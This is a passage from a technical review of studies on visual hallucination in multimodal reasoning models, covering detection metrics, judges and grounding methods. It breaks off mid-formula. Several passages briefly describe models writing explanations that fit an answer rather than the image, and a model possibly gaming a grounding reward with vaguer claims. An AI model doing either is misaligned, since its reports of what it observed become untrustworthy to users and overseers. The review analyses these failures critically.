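Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026) asked in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* whether reasoning models have causes of hallucination specific to them. Researchers already knew that attention to the image declines in models that answer directly, so this decline could not be such a cause.

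They first confirmed a correlation above 0.96 between invented objects in R1-Onevision's reasoning and those in its answers. This is unsurprising because the task, as in the work by Fang and colleagues, was to describe a picture. The more original part of the paper concerns where in the reasoning the inventions occur.

Ma and colleagues divided the reasoning into segments and labelled each one "normal" or "divergent", depending on how strongly it relied on association. GPT-5 proposed the labels and three graduate-level annotators checked them. The divergent segments had about five times the hallucination rate of the normal ones.

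Suppose a photograph shows a pan on a stove. "A pan stands on the stove" would be normal. "Someone is cooking, so there is probably a knife on the counter" would be divergent, because the knife comes from an association with cooking.

This is probably often drift into stored knowledge, but the labels depend on how a passage reads, and no separate test established where its content came from. One could remove the picture, keep the preceding text, and check whether the model still mentions the knife. If it did, the association would be enough to explain the word.

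The labeling may also account for part of the fivefold difference. An annotator who notices that the picture has no knife may be quicker to call a sentence that mentions one divergent, and Ma and colleagues do not describe any precaution against this. The metric could add to the difference too. If they scored segments with CHAIR, as they did the full responses, then "Kitchens usually contain knives" would count as a hallucination whenever the picture has no knife, although it is only background knowledge.

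The experiment also does not establish the paper's conclusion that divergent thinking is unique to reasoning models. A model that describes a kitchen without reasoning first can also add a knife by association. Testing the conclusion would require comparing associative passages in outputs written with and without prior reasoning.

### Finding divergent steps during writing

Labels from GPT-5 and human annotators come too late to change what a model writes, so Ma and colleagues use a signal from inside the model called visual entropy. It measures how widely a word's support is spread over the image.

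1. The model processes the picture and produces a final vector at each of the $m$ visual tokens.
2. The method turns each vector into probabilities for all the words in the vocabulary, as if the model were about to write a word at that spot.
3. For a candidate word $y$, it collects the $m$ probabilities $p_1(y), \dots, p_m(y)$.
4. It computes the entropy of these values:

$$E(y, v) = -\frac{1}{\log m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i(y) \log p_i(y)$$

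Ma and colleagues describe the score as ranging from 0 to 1. That holds only if the $m$ probabilities add up to 1, so the printed formula seems to omit a rescaling step. Without rescaling, a word with little support anywhere in the picture would score close to 0, but the method needs such words to score high.

In a picture with only four visual tokens, and with the rescaling applied, "rock" scores 0.12 if 97% of its support comes from one token and 1% from each of the others. "Branch" scores 1 if its support is spread equally over all four.

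A step counts as divergent when the next word scores above 0.5. The method then multiplies the probability of each candidate word by $e^{-0.75E}$. "Branch" keeps 47% of its probability and "rock" keeps 91%. If the model originally gave "branch" a probability of 50% and "rock" 30%, the adjusted values would be about 24% and 27%, making "rock" the more likely word. At 60% and 30%, "branch" would still be slightly more likely. The method mostly changes close decisions, so an invented detail can remain if the model gave it a high enough probability.

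The score matched the labels very well, with a pseudo-R² (a measure of how well a model predicts categories) above 0.9, but it measures something broader than drift into associated knowledge. It depends only on the word and the picture, and the model can compute it before writing anything, so "stripes" gets the same score in "dark stripes run along its skin" as in "no stripes are visible". A useful general principle could also score high if its words don't correspond to any part of the image.

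Ma and colleagues tested where the penalty matters, using a model called PixelReasoner-7B.

| Steps with the penalty | Descriptions naming an absent object | Accuracy on MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 62.6% |
| Normal steps | 21.8% | 62.7% |
| All steps | 16.1% | 61.4% |
| Divergent steps | 15.4% | 64.0% |

The lack of any effect on normal steps only weakly supports the theory, because the method makes that result likely in advance. On a normal step, the chosen word has a low score, so the penalty hardly reduces its probability. Comparing the penalty on all steps with the penalty on divergent steps is more informative. Both settings removed about the same number of invented objects, but penalising every step reduced accuracy on MathVista, a benchmark of maths problems with images.

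The gain on MathVista is less certain than the drop in invented objects. It was 1.4 points when the model picked words at random according to their probabilities, but only 0.5 when it always picked the most likely word. The drop in invented objects was similar in two other models. Naming fewer objects overall could explain part of that drop, but R1-Onevision also improved from 78.5% to 81.6% on the hardest set of yes/no questions about whether an object is present, where naming fewer objects doesn't help.

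The intervention is therefore good evidence that words without clear support in the picture contribute to hallucination, but it does not show that those words come from stored knowledge.

### A language prior that barely predicts errors

If a language prior produces invented details, then a model's answers without a picture should help to predict its mistakes with one. Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026), in *When Visual Signals Mislead*, tested this for colours, materials and states, with questions such as whether a jacket is leather. They gave each question to three small models twice, once with the photograph and once with a plain grey image. Each time, they recorded the margin between "yes" and "no":

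$$\delta = \text{logit}(\text{yes}) - \text{logit}(\text{no})$$

A logit is the score a model gives a word before converting scores to probabilities. The researchers call the margin with the photograph the "visual signal" and the margin with the grey image the "language prior". They then looked at the three models' 10,791 responses to the 3,597 questions whose right answer was "no", so any "yes" was a hallucination.

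| Model | Correlation of hallucination with the visual signal | Correlation with the language prior |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.755 | 0.177 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 0.760 | 0.066 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.835 | 0.066 |

A classifier that used only the language prior was right 58.5% to 59.0% of the time, against a baseline of 57.9%. The paper concludes that the language prior does not drive this kind of hallucination.

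The high correlations in the middle column prove very little. A model answers "yes" when its margin with the photograph is positive, and every "yes" to these questions is an error. The visual signal is therefore just the model's answer in numerical form, and it includes whatever the language prior contributed to that answer. The paper's additional test has the same flaw. The paper reports no hallucinations in 278 cases where the answer changed from "yes" with the grey image to "no" with the photograph, but "no" was the right answer to all of those questions.

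The 57.9% baseline is also puzzling, because it equals the share of "no" questions in the full set of 6,212. The reported error rates imply that Qwen answered about three-quarters of the "no" questions correctly, so always predicting "no hallucination" on those questions would score about 75%. The classifier figures seem to describe how well the grey-image margin predicts the correct answer, rather than how well it predicts hallucinations.

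The remaining result, a weak correlation with the language prior, counts against a simple theory in which models say "yes" to whatever they usually say "yes" to. But a grey image may not measure a prior well. A model may answer "no" because the image contains no jacket, even if it would tend to call a jacket leather when one appeared.

Other results in the paper are more consistent with stored knowledge contributing to the errors. Colours that a model tended to affirm when shown the grey image also drew more false "yes" answers with photographs. The correlation was 0.42 across 49 colour words, but only 0.03 for materials. Zhang, Zhan and Wang also reduced Qwen's false "yes" answers about colours from 33.8% to 22.2% by subtracting a multiple of the grey-image margin, which suggests that the margin is related to the errors. But part of the improvement came from a general shift towards "no",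 and the F1 score, which also takes missed colours into account, fell from 73.7 to 71.4.

The errors about materials seem to have another cause. A classifier trained on Qwen's vectors at layer 28 of 36 reduced false "yes" answers by 10.8 points, although it missed more of the true ones. So the model had some information about the material that did not reach its answer. Ding and colleagues found something similar in a model that drew five boxes but answered "four". Small additions to the image encoder, trained separately for each of six difficult words such as "rubber" and "paper", reduced their average rate of false "yes" answers from 38.1% to 23.9%.

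None of this directly contradicts Ma and colleagues. A one-word answer about a jacket is too short to contain a chain of associations, and a model could perceive materials poorly in such answers and also drift by association in longer ones.

### When the image overrides a stored fact

Models often gave the usual answer in tests on edited pictures, but a picture can also shift a model away from that answer. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) showed models absurd pictures, such as a wolf howling at the sun, and had them continue a sentence like "The wolf is howling at the". Adding the picture lowered the probability LLaVA-NeXT-7B gave to "moon" from 78% to 17% and raised the probability of "sun" to 26%.

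Across more than 430 such cases, LLaVA-NeXT preferred the usual word to the one that fitted the picture only 27% of the time when it had the image. Gemma 3 did so 24% of the time. The cases were selected because the models preferred the usual word without the picture, and they cover only conspicuous oddities and a choice between two words. The rates are therefore not estimates of how often models choose the word that fits the image in general.

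Ortu and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible by estimating how much each head raised the score of each word. They picked the 20 that most favoured the usual word and the 20 that most favoured the picture's word. In LLaVA-NeXT, the heads that favoured the picture's word gave about 61% of their attention to visual tokens, compared with an average of 22% for the whole model.

These numbers show a weakness of averaged attention curves. LLaVA-NeXT has 1,024 heads, so if those 20 stopped attending to the image altogether, the model's average share of attention on the image would fall by only about 1 percentage point. The average can also drop a lot because of heads that have little to do with the answer.

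To test whether the heads matter, the researchers reduced the attention that the picture-favouring heads gave to the image and increased the attention that the other 20 gave to the text. This raised the rate at which LLaVA-NeXT preferred the usual word from 27% to 74%, while the opposite change lowered it to 16%. In Gemma 3, the first change raised the rate to 83%, from a baseline the paper gives as both 24% and 18%. Similar changes to 100 randomly chosen heads had no substantial effect.

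Suppressing the picture-favouring heads' attention to the image did not stop the models from using it. Accuracy on ordinary questions about whether an object was present stayed the same, whereas removing the image reduced accuracy to chance. Erasing the 10% to 30% of the image that these heads attended to most sharply raised LLaVA-NeXT's preference for the usual word, which levelled off near 80%. Erasing random parts of the same size made little difference.

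This is the strongest causal evidence in these studies, because the question and the picture stayed the same, the change was narrow, and random changes did not reproduce the effect. But it concerns a single word in a sentence that GPT-4o wrote to lead directly to the conflict. A model writing a rationale of several hundred words might never begin a sentence that has to name the sun.

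## Judging each sentence of a rationale against the image

A person or another model can check the finished text one sentence at a time, using only the image. This doesn't require access to the inside of the model that wrote the text, as measuring attention or word probabilities does. The checker needs a rule for what counts as an error, and researchers disagree about what that rule should be.

### One dish, two rules

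In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (August 2026), Mickus, Savelli and colleagues built a benchmark from 20,000 answers to questions about images, in four languages, and had three people mark the errors in each answer. They set a strict rule that annotators should generally treat a new fact as a hallucination if they could not verify it from the image. For example, "This is a beach in Thailand" is an error if the beach could be anywhere, but "This is a street in Paris" is acceptable as a plausible inference if the Eiffel Tower is in the background.

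Hwang, Head and Callison-Burch (2023), in *Grounded Intuition of GPT-Vision's Abilities with Scientific Images*, were more accepting of added information. They studied 42 descriptions that GPT-4 with vision wrote for 21 images, mostly from research papers. They defined hallucination as information in the output that does not appear in the input, but argued that some of it, including accurate general knowledge, is "highly desired". One of their examples is "Egg Biryani is an Indian dish", from a description of a grid of labelled food photographs.

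The name of the dish is acceptable under both rules because it was printed below the photograph. The country is harder to judge. Mickus and colleagues include background explanations in what annotators should mark, and they mark "Mexican" when nothing in a picture of a restaurant shows what food it serves, so an annotator following their guidelines would probably highlight "Indian". Hwang and colleagues also call the country a hallucination, but a helpful one. Their descriptions were meant for people who cannot see the image and may not know the dish.

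The exception for Paris makes the strict rule difficult to apply. The Eiffel Tower identifies Paris only to someone who knows where it stands, just as the word "biryani" suggests India only to someone who knows the dish. A clearer rule separates claims about the picture from background knowledge. The Thailand sentence is a claim about this beach, while the biryani sentence is true whatever the photograph shows.

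For rationales, the strict rule has an awkward consequence. It would count even the useful fact about a snake's backbone as an error.

The permissive rule also has a gap, because a general fact is useful only if the model has correctly identified what the image shows. When Hwang and colleagues put the label "Chicken Noodle Soup" under a photograph of a steak, the model described a bowl of dark broth. Adding true facts about chicken soup would not have improved that description.

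### Scoring only the sentences that describe the picture

*Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of this dispute by leaving general statements out of the score. It uses one model to judge another's reasoning.

1. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, receives the image, the question and the reasoning, and first describes the image briefly.
2. It labels each sentence as perception if the sentence describes or interprets the image, and as reasoning if it goes beyond direct description.
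3. It labels each perception sentence as faithful or unfaithful to the image. Reasoning sentences get no second label.

The resulting score is the Unfaithful Perception Rate:

$$\text{UPR} = \frac{\text{unfaithful perception sentences}}{\text{all perception sentences}}$$

One of the paper's examples asks which of two solutions contains more solute. The model writes that solution A has five particles and solution B has four, then concludes that A has more. The annotation records two perception sentences, one of them unfaithful, so the unfaithfulness rate for this rationale is 50%. The conclusion is not scored, although it depends on the false count.

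Two of the paper's authors tested the judge by annotating 300 rationales written by a model with 7 billion parameters. Their agreement with the judge, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.93 for the number of perception sentences and 0.69 for the number of unfaithful ones. Uppaal and colleagues consider anything above 0.6 acceptable, but agreement about unfaithful sentences was 0.56 on the ScienceQA questions.

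Even 0.69 may overstate the agreement, because the comparison uses only the total number of errors in each rationale. If a person objects to a sentence about colour and Claude objects to a different one about position, both report one error and count as agreeing perfectly. Asking the judge to justify its labels lowered the agreement from 0.69 to 0.65.

Uppaal and colleagues also show that a model can give a right answer after unfaithful sentences, or a wrong one after faithful sentences. The Unfaithful Perception Rate combines right and wrong answers, so it does not measure how often right answers follow unfaithful sentences. But accuracy was a poor guide to faithfulness on MMVP, a benchmark of fine visual details. Of the four reasoning models tested, OpenVLThinker had the highest accuracy (50.7%) and the highest rate of unfaithful perception (11.8%). MM-Eureka was lowest on both, at 30.7%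 and 6.9%.

### Correcting the first false sentence

The same paper includes a correction procedure that needs no training. A second model, the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, looks for the first unfaithful sentence. The original model then rewrites that sentence with the image available, trying up to three times, and continues its reasoning from there. These are the results for ThinkLite-VL, a small reasoning model.

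| Benchmark | Unfaithful perception, before | After | Accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMEvalPro | 13.4% | 4.8% | 78.7% | 82.8% |
| HallusionBench | 22.0% | 7.9% | 55.3% | 64.3% |
| MMVP | 8.4% | 1.7% | 35.0% | 39.7% |

The other three models also wrote fewer unfaithful sentences after correction, but OpenVLThinker's accuracy on MMVP fell from 50.7% to 47.7%.

Individual corrections failed more often than the paper's text suggests. Uppaal and colleagues write that three attempts were enough to correct over 90% of unfaithful steps. According to their table, the procedure tried to rewrite 5,532 steps and failed on 2,217, or 40%. The 90% figure seems to be the share of successful corrections that took no more than three attempts.

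Some of the gain in accuracy may also come from Claude's knowledge of the answer. All the questions are multiple choice, so telling a model that a sentence matching one option is wrong can steer it towards another. When a large Qwen model replaced Claude as the detector on MMVP, unfaithful perception fell almost as far, to 2.1%, but accuracy dropped from 35.0% to 32.0%, so more faithful descriptions were evidently not enough to improve the answers.

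Another problem is that Claude Sonnet 3.7 finds the errors and a closely related model, Claude Sonnet 4, measures how many remain. In a separate test, Sonnet 3.7 reproduced Sonnet 4's labels with an F1 score of 97.8 out of 100 on unfaithful sentences. Claude agrees much less well with people, so part of the improvement may come from sentences that Claude models label faithful but people would not.

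### Right verdicts with the wrong explanation

*When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) examines models that classify memes as harmful or harmless and explain the verdict. A moderator might act on the explanation, so a mistake in it matters even when the verdict is right. The memes came from four datasets about COVID-19, US politics, misogyny and LGBTQ+ Pride.

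One study measured visual errors by breaking each rationale into small factual claims. One model extracted the claims, leaving out the analytical parts, and a vision-language model then judged whether the image supported each one. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B reasoned before its verdict, 73.3% to 81.4% of its claims passed, depending on the dataset. The 32-billion-parameter version did no better, at 69.1% to 80.6%.

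More elaborate reasoning often improved the verdicts without improving the descriptions. U-CoT+, which converts the meme into text and then reasons about the text, raised the smaller model's accuracy on COVID-19 memes from 66.4% to 72.0%, but the share of supported claims fell from 73.3% to 63.9%.

The paper's second category covers rationales that describe the picture correctly but misinterpret it. These errors take three forms:

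- **Over-flagging:** the rationale gives a harmless meme a harmful meaning that its own description does not support.
- **Under-flagging:** the rationale explains away the harm in a harmful meme.
- **Mis-attribution:** the verdict of "harmful" is right, but the rationale gives the wrong target, type of harm or stance.

Mis-attribution can be very common. When Qwen3-VL-8B correctly classified a Pride meme as harmful, its rationale gave the wrong stance about 45% of the time. For COVID-19 memes, the rationale gave the wrong target about 14% of the time. Some of the stance errors may be reasonable disagreements, because a meme's stance can depend on irony.

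Wang and colleagues conclude that models are more likely to invent harm than to overlook it. Qwen3-VL-8B's results on COVID-19 memes fit that conclusion, with 10.4% over-flagging and 1.3% under-flagging. On memes about women, however, its under-flagging rate (17.9%) was higher than its over-flagging rate (11.2%).

### A reward for supported claims

Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write better-grounded rationales, letting it crop, resize and rotate the image. The model received rewards for the right format, the right verdict and the share of its claims that the image supported. It also received a bonus if that share was clearly higher than in a rationale the original model had written without tools, and a penalty if clearly lower.

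After training with the grounding rewards, the image supported between 94.5% and 97.8% of the model's claims, and accuracy was 6 to 17 points higher than the untrained model's. Ordinary reinforcement learning without those rewards achieved most of the accuracy gain, improving verdicts on all four datasets. But it slightly lowered the share of supported claims, so the grounding rewards changed what the model wrote.

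It is less clear that the model learned to look more carefully. The training rewarded the same kind of score that Wang and colleagues used to evaluate the result, and a model can raise its percentage of supported claims by making fewer or vaguer claims. The bonus formula also does not check whether the model used a tool, so the model could earn the bonus through better wording alone.

One of the paper's examples shows how this might happen. In the meme, a man holds a bottle of bleach, and the caption calls it medicine that kills the virus. Thyme, another model that can crop images, misidentified the bleach as cough drops and classified the meme as harmless. The newly trained model correctly classified it as harmful, but its printed rationale refers only to "a product". The rationale contains no false claim about the bottle, but it omits that the product is bleach, which is what makes the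 joke dangerous.

### Does the answer depend on the rationale?

A false sentence can mislead a reader without affecting the answer, if the model ignores what it wrote. Yamaguchi, Nishida and Chijiwa (2025) tested whether models do this in *Rationale-Enhanced Decoding for Multi-modal Chain-of-Thought*. A model first wrote a rationale for a question from GQA, a dataset of questions about visible facts. The researchers then replaced it with one for a different picture and question, and the model gave its answer.

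When Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters had the image, the content of the rationale made almost no difference to its accuracy. It scored 41.76% with its own rationale, 41.75% with the wrong one, and 45.34% with none. The model could use the text, because without the image it scored 37.87% with its own rationale and only 16.21% with the wrong one.

Yamaguchi and colleagues' remedy, called RED, computes two sets of probabilities for each word of the answer. One uses the image $v$ and the question $q$, and the other uses the rationale $r$ and the question. RED multiplies them:

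$$\hat{p}(a_i) \propto p(a_i \mid v, q, a_{<i}) \cdot p(a_i \mid r, q, a_{<i})^{\lambda}$$

Here $a_{<i}$ is the answer so far, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to the rationale. A word needs reasonable support from both sources to get a high probability. The researchers chose $\lambda$ for each model using separate validation questions.

They repeated the swap with rationales written by GPT-4 and with rationales in the form of scene graphs, which are structured lists of objects, properties and relations.

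| Model | No rationale | Own | Swapped | Own, with RED | GPT-4's, with RED | Swapped, with RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B | 40.00% | 44.54% | 44.35% | 45.87% | 48.93% | 39.36% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 45.34% | 44.50% | 44.30% | 47.50% | 50.04% | 43.29% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.88% | 46.69% | 51.76% | 61.92% | 63.11% | 41.74% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 65.22% | 60.43% | 60.91% | 65.91% | 67.88% | 58.70% |

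RED made the content matter. Good rationales now helped every model, and irrelevant ones hurt every model.

The table also weakens the claim that the content of a rationale does not affect a model's answer. Without RED, Qwen scored 5 points lower with its own rationale than with one about an unrelated picture. If the content had no effect, the two scores should have been about the same. Perhaps a plausible but mistaken description of the right picture lowered accuracy more than an obviously irrelevant one, although the paper does not test this. Gemma's results fit the claim better, but equal accuracy does not prove that the individual answers stayed the same.

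Fang and colleagues found that errors in a model's reasoning tend to reappear when it goes on to describe the picture. GQA questions call for short answers that the model can often read directly from the image, so the model may rely less on its earlier text.

### When relying on a rationale makes things worse

RED strengthens the link between the rationale and the answer but does not check the rationale. The second factor in the formula does not include the image, so an invented detail affects it in the same way as a correct observation.

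Suppose the fossil question has only two options, and the image favours "a long, thin body" over "black stripes" by 60% to 40%. The rationale, which includes the invented sentence about stripes, favours "black stripes" by 90% to 10% on its own. With $\lambda = 1$, the products are 0.06 for the body and 0.36 for the stripes, so RED gives the wrong answer a probability of about 86%. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the right answer stays ahead, at about 55%, but a good rationale would also have little influence.

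The results for Qwen show this risk. With swapped rationales, RED reduced its accuracy from 51.76% to 41.74%, which is 19 points below its score without any rationale. Yamaguchi and colleagues present this sensitivity as evidence of faithfulness, but it is evidence only of faithfulness to the rationale's text. They tested irrelevant rationales, not false ones about the right picture. False ones could lower accuracy more because they are more likely to support a specific wrong option, as with the stripes.

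A method like RED therefore makes the most sense after a reliable check of the rationale, but current checks are not reliable enough.

### How far to trust the judges

People often disagree about whether an answer contains an error. On randomly chosen model outputs in the benchmark by Mickus and colleagues, two annotators gave the same verdict about 70% of the time (an agreement score of 0.41). They agreed just under 80% of the time on answers that people had written with deliberate mistakes. Annotators also highlighted different passages. The average overlap was only 32% to 45% of the text that either person had marked, depending on the model that wrote the answer.

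A model judge did not settle these disagreements. Mickus and colleagues had the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 assign each answer one of five error types or "no hallucination". Gemma scored only 46% to 57% on answers from the five models tested, even though a label counted as correct if any of the three annotators had chosen it. The instructions may be part of the reason, because Gemma's prompt defined hallucinations as statements that contradict the image, while the annotators' guidelines also covered statements that the image doesn't support.

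Model judges may also share the weaknesses of the models they assess. The safety study used Qwen3-VL-32B to check claims against memes, but that model often gave wrong answers about unusual properties in ReactBench's edited photographs. Most memes are probably easier to read than those photographs, but a judge that relies on squirrels usually having soft fur could approve that description even when the image contradicts it.

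### True statements that nobody scores

None of these sentence-level methods measures irrelevant background knowledge. The table shows how each would probably treat the four invented sentences about the fossil.

| Sentence | Mickus and colleagues | Uppaal and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A row of small bones crosses the rock | No error | Faithful perception | Supported |
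| A snake's backbone runs the length of its body | Outside fact, marked as an error | Reasoning, not scored | Analysis, not scored |
| Pythons kill their prey by squeezing it | Outside fact, marked as an error | Reasoning, not scored | Analysis, not scored |
| The snake rests on a branch and has dark stripes | Error | Unfaithful perception | Unsupported |

All three methods treat the useful fact about the backbone the same way as the useless one about prey. The strict rule counts both as errors, and the other two leave both out.

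The Unfaithful Perception Rate for these four sentences is 50%, since one of the two perception sentences is false. Adding ten more remarks about how pythons live would leave it at 50%. Adding one true but irrelevant observation, such as the colour of the rock, would lower it to 33%. A model trained to reduce this rate could therefore learn to pad its rationales with descriptions that are easy to get right.

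In the instructions for Uppaal and colleagues' error detector, relevance is only a reason to overlook false visual details that do not matter to the question. The detector has no instruction to remove true but irrelevant sentences.

Human raters scored DDCoT's rationales separately for relevance and authenticity, but they rated each rationale as a whole. For reasoning without images, researchers have built automatic checks of whether individual steps are relevant or redundant. A judge could apply a similar check to the sentences that Uppaal and colleagues label as reasoning, by asking whether each one helps connect an observation to the answer. The sentence about the backbone would pass, and the one about squeezing prey would fail.

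## Trials of methods that tie the explanation to observed features

A judge that checks sentences one at a time can find an invented detail only after a model has written it. Other methods change how the model produces its answer. The model can describe the picture before it reasons, point to the region each step is based on, compare its statements with the picture before it answers, or leave out reasoning the question doesn't need.

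Most trials of these methods count right answers. A higher score may mean that the model observes more accurately, but it can also come from extra training on similar questions or from shorter text, which leaves less room for error.

### Describing the picture first

The DDCoT experiments used one model to examine the image and another to reason. *See, Think, Learn* (Sharma, Gupta and Sadbhawna, 2025) uses a single model for both steps, in a fixed order, and trains it on its own explanations.

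1. The model receives a picture and a multiple-choice question. It writes a caption that stresses details related to the question, then its reasoning, then a conclusion.
2. The researchers keep the output only if the answer is right.
3. For each of those questions, they show the model the right answer and have it explain why every other option is wrong, again starting with a caption.
4. They train the original model on both kinds of explanation and use the result for the next round, for six or seven rounds.

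They tested the method on M³CoT questions in four subject areas and compared it mainly with STaR, an older method for text that they adapted to images. When a model answers wrongly, STaR gives it the right answer and prompts it for a new explanation that leads to that answer. The table gives accuracy for LLaVA-v1.5-7B.

| Method | Commonsense | Language | Natural science | Social science | Average |
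|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering, untrained | 57.58% | 45.02% | 36.40% | 29.62% | 42.16% |
| Caption template, untrained | 53.40% | 40.28% | 33.20% | 27.55% | 38.61% |
| Trained on answers only | 60.22% | 46.92% | 46.10% | 34.24% | 46.87% |
| Trained on own reasoning, no caption | 59.56% | 46.44% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Trained on caption and reasoning | 64.62% | 48.34% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
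| STaR | 64.98% | 48.82% | 53.90% | 41.88% | 52.40% |
| See-Think-Learn | 67.19% | 55.92% | 50.45% | 43.79% | 54.34% |

The paper gives STaR's average as 51.21%, but STaR's four scores average 52.40%. See-Think-Learn therefore leads by about 2 points instead of 3, and STaR did better in natural science.

The template alone made LLaVA worse. Sharma and colleagues tested the stronger Qwen2.5-VL-7B in two of the subject areas. With the template, it scored 76.97%, about the same as with direct answering (77.36%) and well above its score with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting (68.67%). The fixed order seems to have removed most of the harm that reasoning did to this model, but asking for a caption would not have helped a user who wanted only the answer.

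The gains appear with training, and the table's middle rows help explain them. Training on reasoning without a caption was no better than training on answers alone. Adding the caption raised commonsense accuracy by 5 points and language accuracy by 2, which is the best evidence in the paper that describing the image first helps.

The explanations of wrong options added another 2.6 points in commonsense and 7.6 in language. The language questions cover topics such as grammar, figures of speech and reading comprehension, so better observation is unlikely to explain the larger gain. These explanations also add training material, since a question with four options supplies three explanations of wrong answers as well as one of the right answer. Sharma and colleagues did not compare them with an equal amount of other extra material, so some of the benefit may come from the additional training.

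### When the caption is false

One of the paper's examples introduces the thorny devil, a desert lizard, and asks which of two pictured animals, a lizard or a polar bear, is also camouflaged in sand. With ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, LLaVA correctly matched the lizard with the desert and the bear with snow, but then chose the wrong letter. Given the right letter under STaR, the model wrote that the polar bear "is an animal adapted to be camouflaged in a sandy desert".

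The model evidently had correct information about where polar bears live. It seems to have mixed up which letter went with which animal, then changed a true fact to fit the answer. STaR would keep this explanation for training because its final answer is correct. See-Think-Learn avoids this error by discarding failed attempts. With its template, the model wrote that the lizard blends into the sand and the bear does not.

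The model's explanation of the wrong option is less convincing. It describes the bear as a large white animal that stands out in its environment. The two animals are in separate figures, but the model may have put them both in one desert scene. If the bear's picture shows snow, the claim that it stands out is an invented visual detail, which then goes into the training data.

The filter checks only the answer, not the caption. In another example, the image shows a bowl of food with a spoon in it, and the question is what the scene is part of. A version of LLaVA trained without explanations of wrong options described a fork and a knife beside the bowl, though neither is in the picture. It then cited them as evidence for a cooking class, but the right answer was a buffet breakfast. Describing the image first did not help here because the description introduced a false premise.

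The fully trained model mentioned the spoon and chose the buffet. It gave the reason that buffet breakfasts typically include dishes such as pasta, served in bowls with spoons. Pasta is an odd sign of breakfast, and a bowl with a spoon would suit a restaurant or a hotel room just as well. The model observed the spoon accurately but seems to have chosen the general knowledge to suit its answer.

A caption can also contain the conclusion that the reasoning should reach. When asked for the scientific name of a flower, the trained model identified it as *Camellia sasanqua* in the caption, then repeated the name as its reasoning. When asked where a woman on a bench was, it wrote "in a park" in the caption and later ruled out a private garden because the image showed a park. The output included no explanation of what distinguished the park from a garden, but it did include the irrelevant detail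 that a white shirt is casual and comfortable.

Sharma and colleagues had three people compare explanations for 150 questions from each subject area, without knowing which method had produced each explanation. The raters preferred See-Think-Learn's explanations 35% more often than STaR's. The comparison included only questions that both methods had answered correctly, so it left out any false captions that led to wrong answers. See-Think-Learn's explanations are also more detailed by design, and raters may have liked the detail without checking each statement.

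### Coordinates for each step

A caption covers the whole picture, so a reader may not know which part supports a claim. In *Grounded Chain-of-Thought for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had models add box coordinates to each reasoning step. For the fossil, "a long row of small bones" would come with a box around those bones.

The researchers built their dataset from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with labelled objects and relations. A program matched region descriptions to objects, linked the objects in a graph and followed paths through it to create chains of several steps. A language model then turned the results into naturally worded questions. The dataset has 23,028 training examples and 994 test questions. The questions ask for an object's attribute, for its category, or whether a description is correct.

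A box counts as right if its overlap with the reference box is more than half of the area that the two cover together. Wu and colleagues then measure how well answers and boxes agree:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{n_{\text{both}}}{n_{\text{both}} + n_{\text{answer only}} + n_{\text{box only}}}$$

Here $n_{\text{both}}$ is the number of questions where the answer and the box were both correct, and the other two terms count questions where only one of them was correct. Questions where both were wrong are not counted.

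The researchers retrained LLaVA from scratch, replacing some of its usual training examples with an equal number from the new dataset.

| Model | Right answers | Right boxes | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B, usual training | 70.0% | 9.8% | 10.1% |
| LLaVA-7B, grounded training | 74.5% | 63.3% | 58.1% |
| LLaVA-13B, usual training | 70.6% | 12.7% | 13.1% |
| LLaVA-13B, grounded training | 76.4% | 67.1% | 61.8% |
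| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.1% | 64.3% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 74.8% | 39.6% | 39.0% |

Wu and colleagues treat low consistency as a sign of hallucination, but a model can recognize an object and still be bad at writing its coordinates. The smallest LLaVA-OneVision model answered 64.0% of the questions correctly but drew no correct boxes, probably because it could not produce them in the required form. Conversely, when asked for the box before the answer, Qwen2.5-VL-72B drew 75.4% of the boxes correctly but answered only 9.6% of the questions correctly, which looks more like a failure to follow the format than a failure to recognize the objects.

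A simple calculation suggests how much of the rise in consistency comes from better boxes alone. If right answers and right boxes occurred independently, with rates $a$ and $g$, the expected consistency would be

$$\frac{ag}{a + g - ag}$$

For the trained LLaVA-7B on questions about whether a description is correct, the figure expected by chance is 57.0% and the reported figure is 56.9%, so right boxes went with right answers no more often than chance would produce. For attributes, the expected figure is 53.4% and the reported one is 56.1%. The link is clear only for questions about an object's category, with 44.9% expected and 61.3% reported. The training taught the model to locate things, but it is much less clear that its answers came to depend on what it located.

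The gain of 4.5 points in right answers is similarly uncertain, because familiarity with the question types could explain some of it. The test questions came from the same source and procedure as the training questions, and the researchers did not compare the model with one trained on the same questions without coordinates. They also did not measure whether the replacement reduced the model's general knowledge, and showed only selected examples from other tasks.

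Even a perfect box doesn't show that the explanation is true. A model could write "Dark stripes run along its skin" and draw an accurate box around the fossil. The box would help a reader find where to look for the stripes, but the scoring would count it as right whether or not the stripes were there.

### Rewarding useful looks

Some models can enlarge part of a picture while they reason. The model writes coordinates, a program returns that part of the picture as a new image, and the model continues its reasoning. The model's output determines when a part is enlarged and which part it is, whereas the experiments that inserted a second copy of the picture did so at fixed points.

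In *From Illusion to Intention*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to look in the right places with a method called Visual Rationale Learning. They reduced about 200,000 samples to 8,000, each with a question and a reference region that contains the evidence. They removed questions with very large regions and gave less weight to those the model could answer without looking closely.

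The model earns rewards for a right answer, for the correct format and for its looks. For the $k$-th look, let $u_k$ be the overlap between the crop and the reference region, measured as for the boxes above. The reward is

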